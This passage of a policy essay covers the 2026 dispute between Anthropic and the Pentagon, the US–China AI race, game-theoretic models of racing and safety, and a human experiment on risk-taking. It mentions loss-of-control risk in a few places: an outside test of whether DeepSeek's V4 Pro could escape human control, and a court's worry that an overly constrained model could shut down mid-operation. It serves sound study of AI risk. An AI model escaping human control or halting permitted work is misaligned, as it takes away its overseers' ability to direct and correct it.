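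By late February 2026 the department had given Anthropic a deadline. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the request to allow all lawful uses simple common sense and warned that Anthropic's limits could endanger military operations. He wrote in a post quoted by Common Dreams, "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions.

Anthropic's chief executive refused the day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude lawfully would not prevent this. He also objected to using current models in fully autonomous weapons because they were too unreliable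 to select and attack targets without a human, though he thought such weapons might one day prove vital to national defence. He offered to help improve their reliability, and accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

According to Amodei, the department had threatened to go further by labeling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a category meant for foreign adversaries, or by using the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. He pointed out that these threats were contradictory, because they treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

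The government carried out the first threat and went further. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The contract soon became a small part of Anthropic's income, as the company was taking in $200 million in just over a day by the third quarter of 2026. The ban on contractors was a greater danger because it could have made Anthropic lose many of its business customers.

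### What Anthropic's rivals did

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, shortly after the designation. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, the company claimed to have kept the two limits Anthropic wanted and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also said it had asked for the same contract terms to be available to every AI company, and that the government should not treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

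The contract allows "all lawful purposes". It forbids using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", which mostly repeats a duty the military already has. OpenAI has replied to such criticism that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so a later change would not loosen the limits. OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. The company also operates its own filters, and some of its staff with security clearance monitor the work.

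Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's assurances about surveillance misleading. On 2 March OpenAI published new wording that bars the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. It also said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. These changes address Amodei's example of purchased data fairly directly. The limit on weapons is weaker because it still applies only where existing rules require human control.

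More than 100 Google employees asked for limits like Anthropic's on military use of Gemini, Fortune reported, and staff of both Google and OpenAI later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. But on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with both Google and OpenAI, along with six other companies: SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Reflection, a start-up, had not yet publicly released a model.

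Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in a letter to Hegseth that the department had disclosed almost nothing about these contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use". She cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the deals would press Anthropic to drop its limits. She also noted that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, so a standard of lawful use does not rule them out. The department said publicly that having several suppliers would prevent "vendor lock", or dependence on a single company. That concern was reasonable, since Claude had at first been the only AI model on the classified networks, according to the Miami Herald. The two motives are compatible, because the new suppliers gave the Pentagon both a backup and more bargaining power.

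### Where the dispute stands

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts, and the results conflict. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. Weinger (2026) reports in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, but found the wider measures "illegal and baseless". She noted that officials kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, which did not fit a real fear of sabotage. She also blocked the ban on Anthropic across the federal government and the order barring contractors from doing any business with the company.

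On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that an overly constrained model could shut down during a military operation. The judges also rejected the retaliation claim. In April, the same court had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court gave more weight to the military's control over its technology during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses.

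The appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with agencies and contractors. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided whether to do so by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases.

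So far, Anthropic has kept its limits and continued to grow. A company with strong commercial sales can refuse a government's terms and survive, but a start-up that depended on defence contracts would find that much harder. The Pentagon has also found other suppliers, and Anthropic's refusal could not stop it from using a rival's model for the same purposes.

### The case for state competition

Supporters of a national AI effort argue that a country without comparable AI may be unable to defend itself against an adversary whose armed forces use AI to plan faster or find software weaknesses sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept this argument. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, writes that democracies need AI to defeat autocratic adversaries, and says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He also supports strict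 export controls on chips, which would also help Anthropic compete with Chinese companies.

Another concern is who controls technology the state depends on. After the appeals court's ruling in April, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that authority over military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. A president, unlike the head of a company, answers to voters. This is a serious argument against letting suppliers decide military policy, but a weaker one for punishing a supplier that openly states its limits before a sale, because the buyer can go elsewhere.

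Governments also want resilience, the ability to keep working when a supplier fails or withdraws. In his strategy memo, Hegseth called for modular systems, so that the military can replace one company's model with another's. European governments worry about depending on a few American companies and on chips that Washington can withhold, which is partly why the EU wants its own computing centres.

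These arguments justify paying for capable models, backup suppliers and domestic compute, but they do not by themselves justify less testing. Soldiers would also suffer if a model failed in combat, and the Pentagon could not easily fix that by switching suppliers afterwards.

### "If we slow down, China wins"

Opponents of safety rules often argue on security grounds that the first country to build much more capable AI will gain a lasting advantage, that China is close behind, and that any rule which delays American companies therefore helps China. The idea has support beyond the present administration. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks.

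In September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies asked for slower development, Trump answered, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* reports that he thought tighter safety rules could give China an edge. He insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. Yet his administration had its own plan to vet frontier models, so it did not treat every check as helping China.

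Companies also cite competition with China. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called in August for measures that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Amodei also wants America to stay ahead of China, but he wants safety work to have time to catch up. Export controls could provide some of that time if they widen the American lead. Fear of China can therefore support either fewer safety rules or stricter chip controls.

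If the American lead is only about the three months that Epoch AI estimated for open-weight models, a six-month pause by American companies alone could let Chinese developers catch up. A few weeks of extra testing would reduce the lead much less, but the slogan doesn't distinguish between the two delays.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that racing is itself dangerous. They warn that the United States might lose. Fear of falling behind could also make war more likely, because AI is harder to count than missiles and each side may misjudge the other's strength. Worst of all, a country that neglects safety to arrive first could lose control of the system it builds, and then no country would win. They also report that some analysts doubt a lead would last long, because they expect spies to steal the winner's technology.

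### Is China racing for the same goal?

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Chinese cabinet's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports this conclusion. It calls for the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet these adoption targets with models somewhat behind the frontier.

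Some Chinese companies have higher ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal, and DeepSeek was founded to pursue AGI. It is also unclear what the Chinese government would do with more compute. Chinese developers may be running fewer very large training projects because they lack chips, not interest. If so, easier access to American chips could start the race that American officials say is already under way.

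Chinese safety policy is also changing. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public, but those rules deal largely with what a model may say, including about politics. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a policy document from September 2026, explicitly covers loss of control over AI. Officials have also announced plans for legislation on the full life cycle of AI.

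Until recently, companies had published little about safety. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6% of them. In the following weeks, Tencent released an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent tests of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba kept its most powerful new model closed.

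These steps are voluntary and very recent, so they are weak evidence of how Chinese companies would behave under commercial pressure. The government's interest in controlling AI may last longer. Thorbecke points out that the Communist Party is preoccupied with control and has little reason to tolerate machines that escape it, even though officials publicly dismiss talk of existential threats as American fearmongering. China could therefore regulate AI for its own reasons, whether or not it trusts the United States.

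Formal cooperation has been limited. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders opposed letting AI act autonomously in major military actions. This position is close to one of the limits Anthropic asked the Pentagon to accept in February.

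## Economic models of when rivalry reduces safety

Companies and governments both justify developing AI quickly by pointing to rivals who might develop it first. Whether rivalry makes them less careful depends on how much the winner gains, how close the rivals are in progress and what each knows about the others. Researchers have studied these conditions with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own.

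Nobody has measured some of the main quantities in these models, such as the chance of a catastrophe, so the numbers below are illustrations rather than forecasts. The models are more useful for identifying which assumptions lead to a dangerous race and which changes would make it safer.

### How a close rival reduces the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that researchers still cite and modify. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system will be safe if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins.

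A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 - e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for "enmity", or how much worse a team considers a rival's safe victory than its own. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s - D. Its system would then be safe with a probability of about s - D, which is also what overtaking is worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader's system is safe with probability s, and the follower can expect s(1 - e). It therefore stays behind only if:

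s - D ≤ s(1 - e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1, where D is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could overtake it with a safety level of 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3 rather than the 0.25 it would get by staying behind. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with D as the lead over the second-best team.

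They also compare what happens when teams know less. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. A team can therefore lead by up to 2 points, but it gains only 1 point by giving up all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
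| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. Surprisingly, information about capabilities can also increase the danger. A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only adds risk. But two teams that know they are close can see that a small cut would decide the race.

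There are exceptions to both findings. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks. Adding teams then makes the race safer if skill matters enough, because a weak team is less likely to win. In this model, less enmity always makes the race safer. With two fully informed teams, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies. Enmity between them may be low if being first brings only a modest advantage, or if a disaster would damage the wider economy they all depend on. A windfall clause, a promise to share exceptional profits from AI, could lower enmity further because the losers would receive some of those profits.

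Anthropic and OpenAI both test their models and pay for safeguards. Yet if they really are "neck and neck", D is close to zero, and the formula, applied literally, implies that the leader should take almost no precautions. The economic model leaves out several possible reasons for this discrepancy, including legal liability, the views of staff, and customers who will pay for a safer product. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down and that teams choose their safety level only once.

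### More companies, and a prize with negative value

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that harms every company. When more companies share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

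They also find a critical market size above which companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, while in smaller markets companies can expect to gain from achieving it. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well compete and "hope to be the one that wins".

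A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose four equal companies compete for a prize worth 100. A catastrophe would cost each of them 300, and it has a probability of 40% whoever wins. Even a company certain to arrive first would expect to lose:

0.6 × 100 - 0.4 × 300 = -60

A company that competes has a one-in-four chance of winning, so its expected result is 0.25 × 0.6 × 100 - 0.4 × 300 = -105. If it leaves while the others continue, it still faces the same risk of catastrophe but has no chance of the prize, so its expected result is -120. Competing is therefore the better choice for each company, although all four would be better off if nobody raced.

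The conclusion depends on how much one company's departure would change the risk. In this example, a company would be better off leaving if that lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than five percentage points. A minor competitor could hardly expect its departure to have that much effect, but one of two or three leaders might.

Bueno de Mesquita also concludes that company heads who ask for regulation while investing billions in AI may want common rules not only out of concern for the public but also because the rules would let them spend more on safety without falling behind. This explanation is consistent with the calls for slower development in September 2026, though it doesn't prove what motivated them.

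In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer. But when there are few companies, it can also make AGI safer, since they spend some of the extra resources on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, or a cautious public project, can improve matters in some circumstances. Their result about the number of companies assumes that the whole industry shares a fixed pool of resources. In practice, investors have kept adding money as the rivalry intensified, so a merger might leave the remaining companies with more to spend on speed as well as on safety.

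### When two companies would stop

Real companies watch each other and can change their plans. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that keep improving their technology until each decides to stop for good. A company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either company continues, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. This risk comes from developing the technology, not using it, so it disappears once both have stopped. They then keep earning from what they have built.

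Under their stopping rule, a company continues development while the percentage by which a little more work would raise its profits, if its rival stood still, is higher than the hazard. The hazard is the rate at which disaster occurs given that it has not happened yet. For example, a company keeps going if another month of work would raise all its future profits by 3% and carries a 2% risk of losing them.

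This rule makes companies too optimistic. Each calculates its gain as if its rival were about to stop, but the rival also advances and takes back some of the profit. Both therefore go further than they would if they decided together.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which companies compete for shares of a market. With a year as the unit of time, suppose better technology raises the value of the market to a company at a rate of 30% a year. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows at 40% a year. If the two companies always split the market evenly, they stop when the hazard reaches 30%:

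ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) ÷ 0.40 ≈ 1.0 year

Now suppose customers move towards whichever product is better, so that pulling ahead would raise profit at a rate of 80% a year. The companies may then continue until the hazard reaches 80%:

ln(0.80 ÷ 0.20) ÷ 0.40 ≈ 3.5 years

The total chance of disaster by the time the companies stop is about 22% in the first case and 78% in the second. The technology and its dangers are the same in both, and only the reward for being ahead differs. Even without that reward, the companies accept a considerable risk because they count only their own lost profits, not the harm to everyone else.

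These stopping points rest on the assumption that each company immediately sees when the other stops. Neither company then goes past the limit, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and want to stop too.

If news of a stop travels slowly, the company that stops first falls behind while its rival continues. With a long enough delay, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, though there are still equilibria in which both companies stop. In one numerical example, the delay has to average about 15 times the expected wait for a disaster, so slow news alone may seldom cause an endless race.

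Distrust is a more serious problem. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival might be "crazy", meaning that it would never stop whatever happened. Using the same example and an average delay of twice the expected wait for a disaster, their formulas give three ranges:

| Belief that the rival would stop in response | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both companies always race until disaster |
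| About 9% to 17% | Both may stop together, or both may race forever |
| Above about 17% | Stopping first can pay, and an endless race becomes less likely as trust rises |

These thresholds are low because the hazard in the example is extremely high. With a less dangerous technology, a company would lose more by stopping alone and would need to trust its rival more.

Better monitoring can also do harm when trust is low. Two companies might agree to stop on the same day, but each is tempted to continue until it has seen the other stop. When monitoring brings news of a rival sooner, a company loses less by waiting, so the agreement can fail. If the news comes faster still, a company can risk stopping first because a reasonable rival will soon follow.

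Information makes the race more dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice* but often makes it safer in the newer model. In the older model, teams learn how close their rivals are but cannot respond to one another's restraint, whereas in the newer one they learn that a rival has stopped. Publishing benchmark scores might therefore encourage a race, while evidence of restraint could help to end it.

The assumption that the danger ends when development stops matters a great deal. If a technology remained dangerous afterwards, a company would gain less safety by stopping. It would then compare its profit growth with how fast the danger was increasing, not with how great the danger already was, so a severe but constant risk would give it no reason to stop.

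### Slowing down to let safety catch up

Most proposals for pacing don't ask companies to stop forever. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction g of the companies' maximum speed, and "pacing" means keeping level with it. There is no risk as long as the more advanced company stays within what safety knowledge can handle. If it goes past that limit, both companies face a hazard that may grow the further it goes.

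Three things decide whether companies race: the speed of safety progress, the profit each gains from its own development (α) and the profit it loses from its rival's (β). They sum up the danger of racing in a single number, the "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard that would make a race worth the same to the companies as the changing one they actually face. Two cutoffs separate the outcomes:

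lower cutoff = (1 - g)(α - β)

upper cutoff = (1 - g)α

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the maximum speed, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard in the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only; permanent pacing cannot last |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing are possible |
| Above 1 | Pacing; constant racing is no longer an equilibrium |

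A company that races earns at least what it would if both raced, whatever its rival does. If the risk is so low that this minimum is more than it would earn from pacing, it will race.

In the more troubling middle range, both companies would earn more by pacing, but each still races if it expects the other to. At an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader with a small head start would earn 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit rate if it raced from the start, and 0.3396 if it slowed down until its rival caught up and then raced again. Racing from the start earns only about 1.5% more, but the leader would still choose it.

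Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If safety advanced at 90% of the maximum speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so companies would pace themselves at much lower levels of danger. Patience also helps, as long as the hazard grows as companies move further ahead of safety knowledge, because patient companies give more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because rivals may not learn that a company has sped up until it releases a model it has been using internally. If safety advances at half the full speed of development, and companies release models six months after developing them, a company that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone can respond. In the middle range, pacing can last only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from revealing their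 internal progress, for example by having an evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

The result assumes that companies can tell how far safety knowledge reaches. But developers disagree about what their tests prove, and a company that wants to move faster has a reason to interpret the results generously. The model also assumes that safety knowledge advances by itself, while real safety researchers need compute that the company could use for something else. On the other hand, the companies in the model care only about profit, and pacing would be easier to sustain if their leaders also cared about harm to the public.

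### How much slower a common rule would be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the gap between racing and coordination. In its model, three companies each decide how much of their compute to put into capability research, while safety research always gets 5%. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

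In one model, racing companies put 50% of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that serves their joint interest would leave only 0.06% of compute for capability research. They would then take 69 months to finish, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. A common rule that could delay completion by at most 12 months would still reduce the chance to 47%.

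The comparison depends on how much safety each company requires before it accepts another month of delay. Gan calls this the company's "hurdle", and measures it as a reduction in total hazard. For a racing company it is:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N - 1)π

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much less they value money that arrives a month later. The prize for commercial leadership makes up a share π of the industry's final value, and κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning it. With Gan's numbers, the hurdle comes to:

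3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3% a month

Under a common rule, the hurdle is just the discount rate, 0.25%. Without one, two forces raise it. Each company counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, because the rest falls on its two rivals, and this externality adds 0.5 percentage points. The contest for the prize adds another 7.5 points. A common rule removes the contest because some company wins the prize whatever the speed, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from hurrying.

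The contest appears to matter far more than the externality, but its share of the extra catastrophe risk depends on which force one removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of that gap. The two forces multiply each other, since a company that ignores most of the danger will take larger risks for the same prize.

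| Share of the risk gap due to the contest | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

At the lower level of risk, the externality is on average the larger cause, so policies that shrink the prize would achieve less than policies that make companies bear the cost of the danger they create.

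Gan also finds that more rivals make the race faster and more dangerous. Two companies would take about 28 months to finish, with a 53% risk, while four or five would take less than 15 months, with an 81% risk. This happens even though Gan, unlike Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, lets every new company bring its own compute.

Gan's most unexpected result is that companies would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule if they all immediately published all their findings about capabilities. None could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also advance the whole industry equally, and the company would bear the danger in the same proportion as it enjoyed the benefits.

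Real open-weight releases are very different from the openness assumed in the economic model. They often come months after the work is done, and companies keep much of their research secret. Foreign rivals can also use them, which the economic model leaves out. If one company publishes an AI model while its rivals keep theirs closed, it may push them to release something better. The result therefore gives little support to today's partial openness as a way to slow the race.

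Restraint by a single company also achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three slows to the coordinated level, the other two reduce their research only from 50% to 35% of compute. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. The White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race in this model because it sets no limit on speed.

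In a more hopeful model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that can credibly commit to a slower and safer path leads its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that rivals' response to a small change depends on the size of the prize. They slow down when the prize is large compared with what each company would own anyway, and speed up when it is small. A company considering a unilateral pause would need to know which case applies, and nobody has measured this.

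Gan states that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that racing would take exactly 18 months, so only the figure of 69 months is a result of the model. With a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, or a risk below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed race.

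In this model, delay makes AI safer only because safety researchers keep learning. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not require it. The model also assumes that companies earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period. Real developers have signed compute contracts, so a five-year slowdown could bankrupt some of them unless customers kept paying for existing models.

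### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled the race to AGI as this game and concluded that incentives will favour speed until countries can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with the same game between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage.

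If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to pause is worth little without strong enforcement, because each side would gain by breaking it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that if the risk of catastrophe is high enough, the race is instead a "stag hunt", a game in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does.

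The argument needs only a few assumptions. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds it safely, that side gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both build it, each has an equal chance of winning. If the AI gets out of control, each side loses 9. The table shows one side's expected result when the chance of losing control is 5% or 20%.

| Chance of losing control | Own choice | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
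|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Build | 0.50 | -0.45 |
| 5% | Pause | 0 | -1.40 |
| 20% | Build | -1.00 | -1.80 |
| 20% | Pause | 0 | -2.60 |

At 5%, building is better whatever the rival does, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building is still better if the rival builds, but pausing is better if the rival pauses. The change comes at a threshold that depends on how a catastrophe compares with a victory:

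gain from winning ÷ (gain from winning + cost of catastrophe) = 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%

The threshold falls to 1% if a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and rises to 50% if the two are equal in size. A reader of the essay objected that some leaders may value winning very highly, for instance because they hope advanced AI will extend their own lives. This would raise the threshold. The author replied that government leaders probably don't think this way, although the heads of AI companies might.

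Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion in both of their more detailed models. When the risk is low, a company continues regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is higher, companies may be able to hold back if each expects the other to do so. People who disagree about whether an agreement is possible may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous AI is.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, go further and argue that racing is in nobody's own interest. They warn of war, a danger they also stress in their later paper with Rendall, and expect a race to make safety research less effective. They doubt that the winner would gain as much as many people expect. They consider cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, a much safer way to prevent an adversary from dominating.

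In the table, a more dangerous race and a smaller prize both make building less attractive when the rival pauses. But their argument is mainly about states and the public interest. A company's shareholders would receive much of the profit from winning and suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so racing could still benefit the company when it hurt everyone else.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives another reply, which applies to states. In its model, the danger of a shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision. The right-hand column of the table shows how this can happen. If the rival will build anyway, the 20% risk lowers a side's payoff by 1.80 whether that side builds or pauses. Only the fear of losing to the rival then affects the choice, so both sides race. The danger does not cancel out if the rival might pause, because building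 would then create a risk that otherwise would not exist.

The essay accepts that verification and assurance remain the hard part. With the numbers in the table and a 20% risk, pausing is the better choice only if a country is at least 44% sure that its rival will pause too. The essay is right that a greater fear of losing does not turn the race back into a prisoner's dilemma, but such fear does make cooperation harder. If losing meant a loss of 5 instead of 1, the country would have to be about 71% sure before it paused.

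## Evidence on what rivalry does to safety decisions

Economic models can show when a rival gives a company reason to be less careful, but not whether people respond that way. Direct evidence is scarce because nobody can rerun the last few years of AI development without the competition. One recent experiment put people in a simplified AI race. Most of the other evidence comes from safety testers, published documents and company staff, and often has more than one plausible explanation.

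### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to act for a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe move advanced a player 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5. Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately. Two safe players got 1 point each, and two unsafe players got 2 each. If only one player was unsafe, that player got 2.4 points and the other got 0.6.

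The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Only a winning or tied player could suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

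Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and the maximum risk is 60%. Two players who always choose safe get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins outright and can expect:

(8 × 1 + 2.4 + 100) × (1 - 0.60 × 1/9) ≈ 103 points

Each player is tempted to be slightly less careful than the other, but if both choose the unsafe option every time, each can expect only about 27 points.

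Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected players to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe moves.

| Maximum risk | Players analysed | Average share of unsafe moves | Players from South Africa |
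|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 69% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 23% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 43% |

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first two behaved. Its players took more risks, but the groups played months apart and had a different mix of nationalities, so the lower risk may not be the only reason. Once the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant. (One caption in the paper has the difference the wrong way round, but the averages are clear.)

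Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the 338 players' choices. These analyses were exploratory, so a new experiment would have to confirm them. The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose unsafe if their rival had just done so. The coefficient was 0.607, which is a change in the logarithm of the odds:

e^0.607 ≈ 1.83

The odds of an unsafe move were therefore about 80% higher. A player who would otherwise have made an unsafe move half the time would make one about 65% of the time. This estimate applies to players who were roughly level with their rival and had just made a safe move.

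The size of the effect depends on the statistical method. The type of analysis registered in advance, which allows each pair its own general level of risk-taking, estimated the increase in the odds at only about 33%, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of the larger figure may therefore come from pairs who took many risks throughout, rather than from replies to a particular move.

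Being ahead made players more careful, but only in some situations. When both players had just chosen safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about 26%, which is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that a larger lead allows more safety. But leaders who had just played unsafe were, if anything, slightly more likely to do so again as their lead grew. The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, therefore overstates the results.

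### From players to companies

The experiment suggests that some people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks too, even when they bear those risks themselves. It cannot show that competition made players take more risks overall, because every player had a rival and raced for the same prize. To test that, researchers would need a comparison group whose members played alone or for a smaller prize.

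Companies also differ from the players in ways that could make them more or less careful. Much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people outside the company, so a company might be less careful than the players, who risked a few pounds themselves. But a company also has a reputation to protect, and its staff and lawyers can object to a risky decision. Players saw their rival's choice after every round, whereas a developer can see when a rival launches a model but usually knows much less about how thoroughly the rival tested it. A company may therefore cut its own testing in the mistaken belief that its rivals have cut theirs.

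### Less time for testers

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to evaluate new models to just days, sometimes less than a week. GPT-4, released in 2023, had been tested for six months. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, one tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

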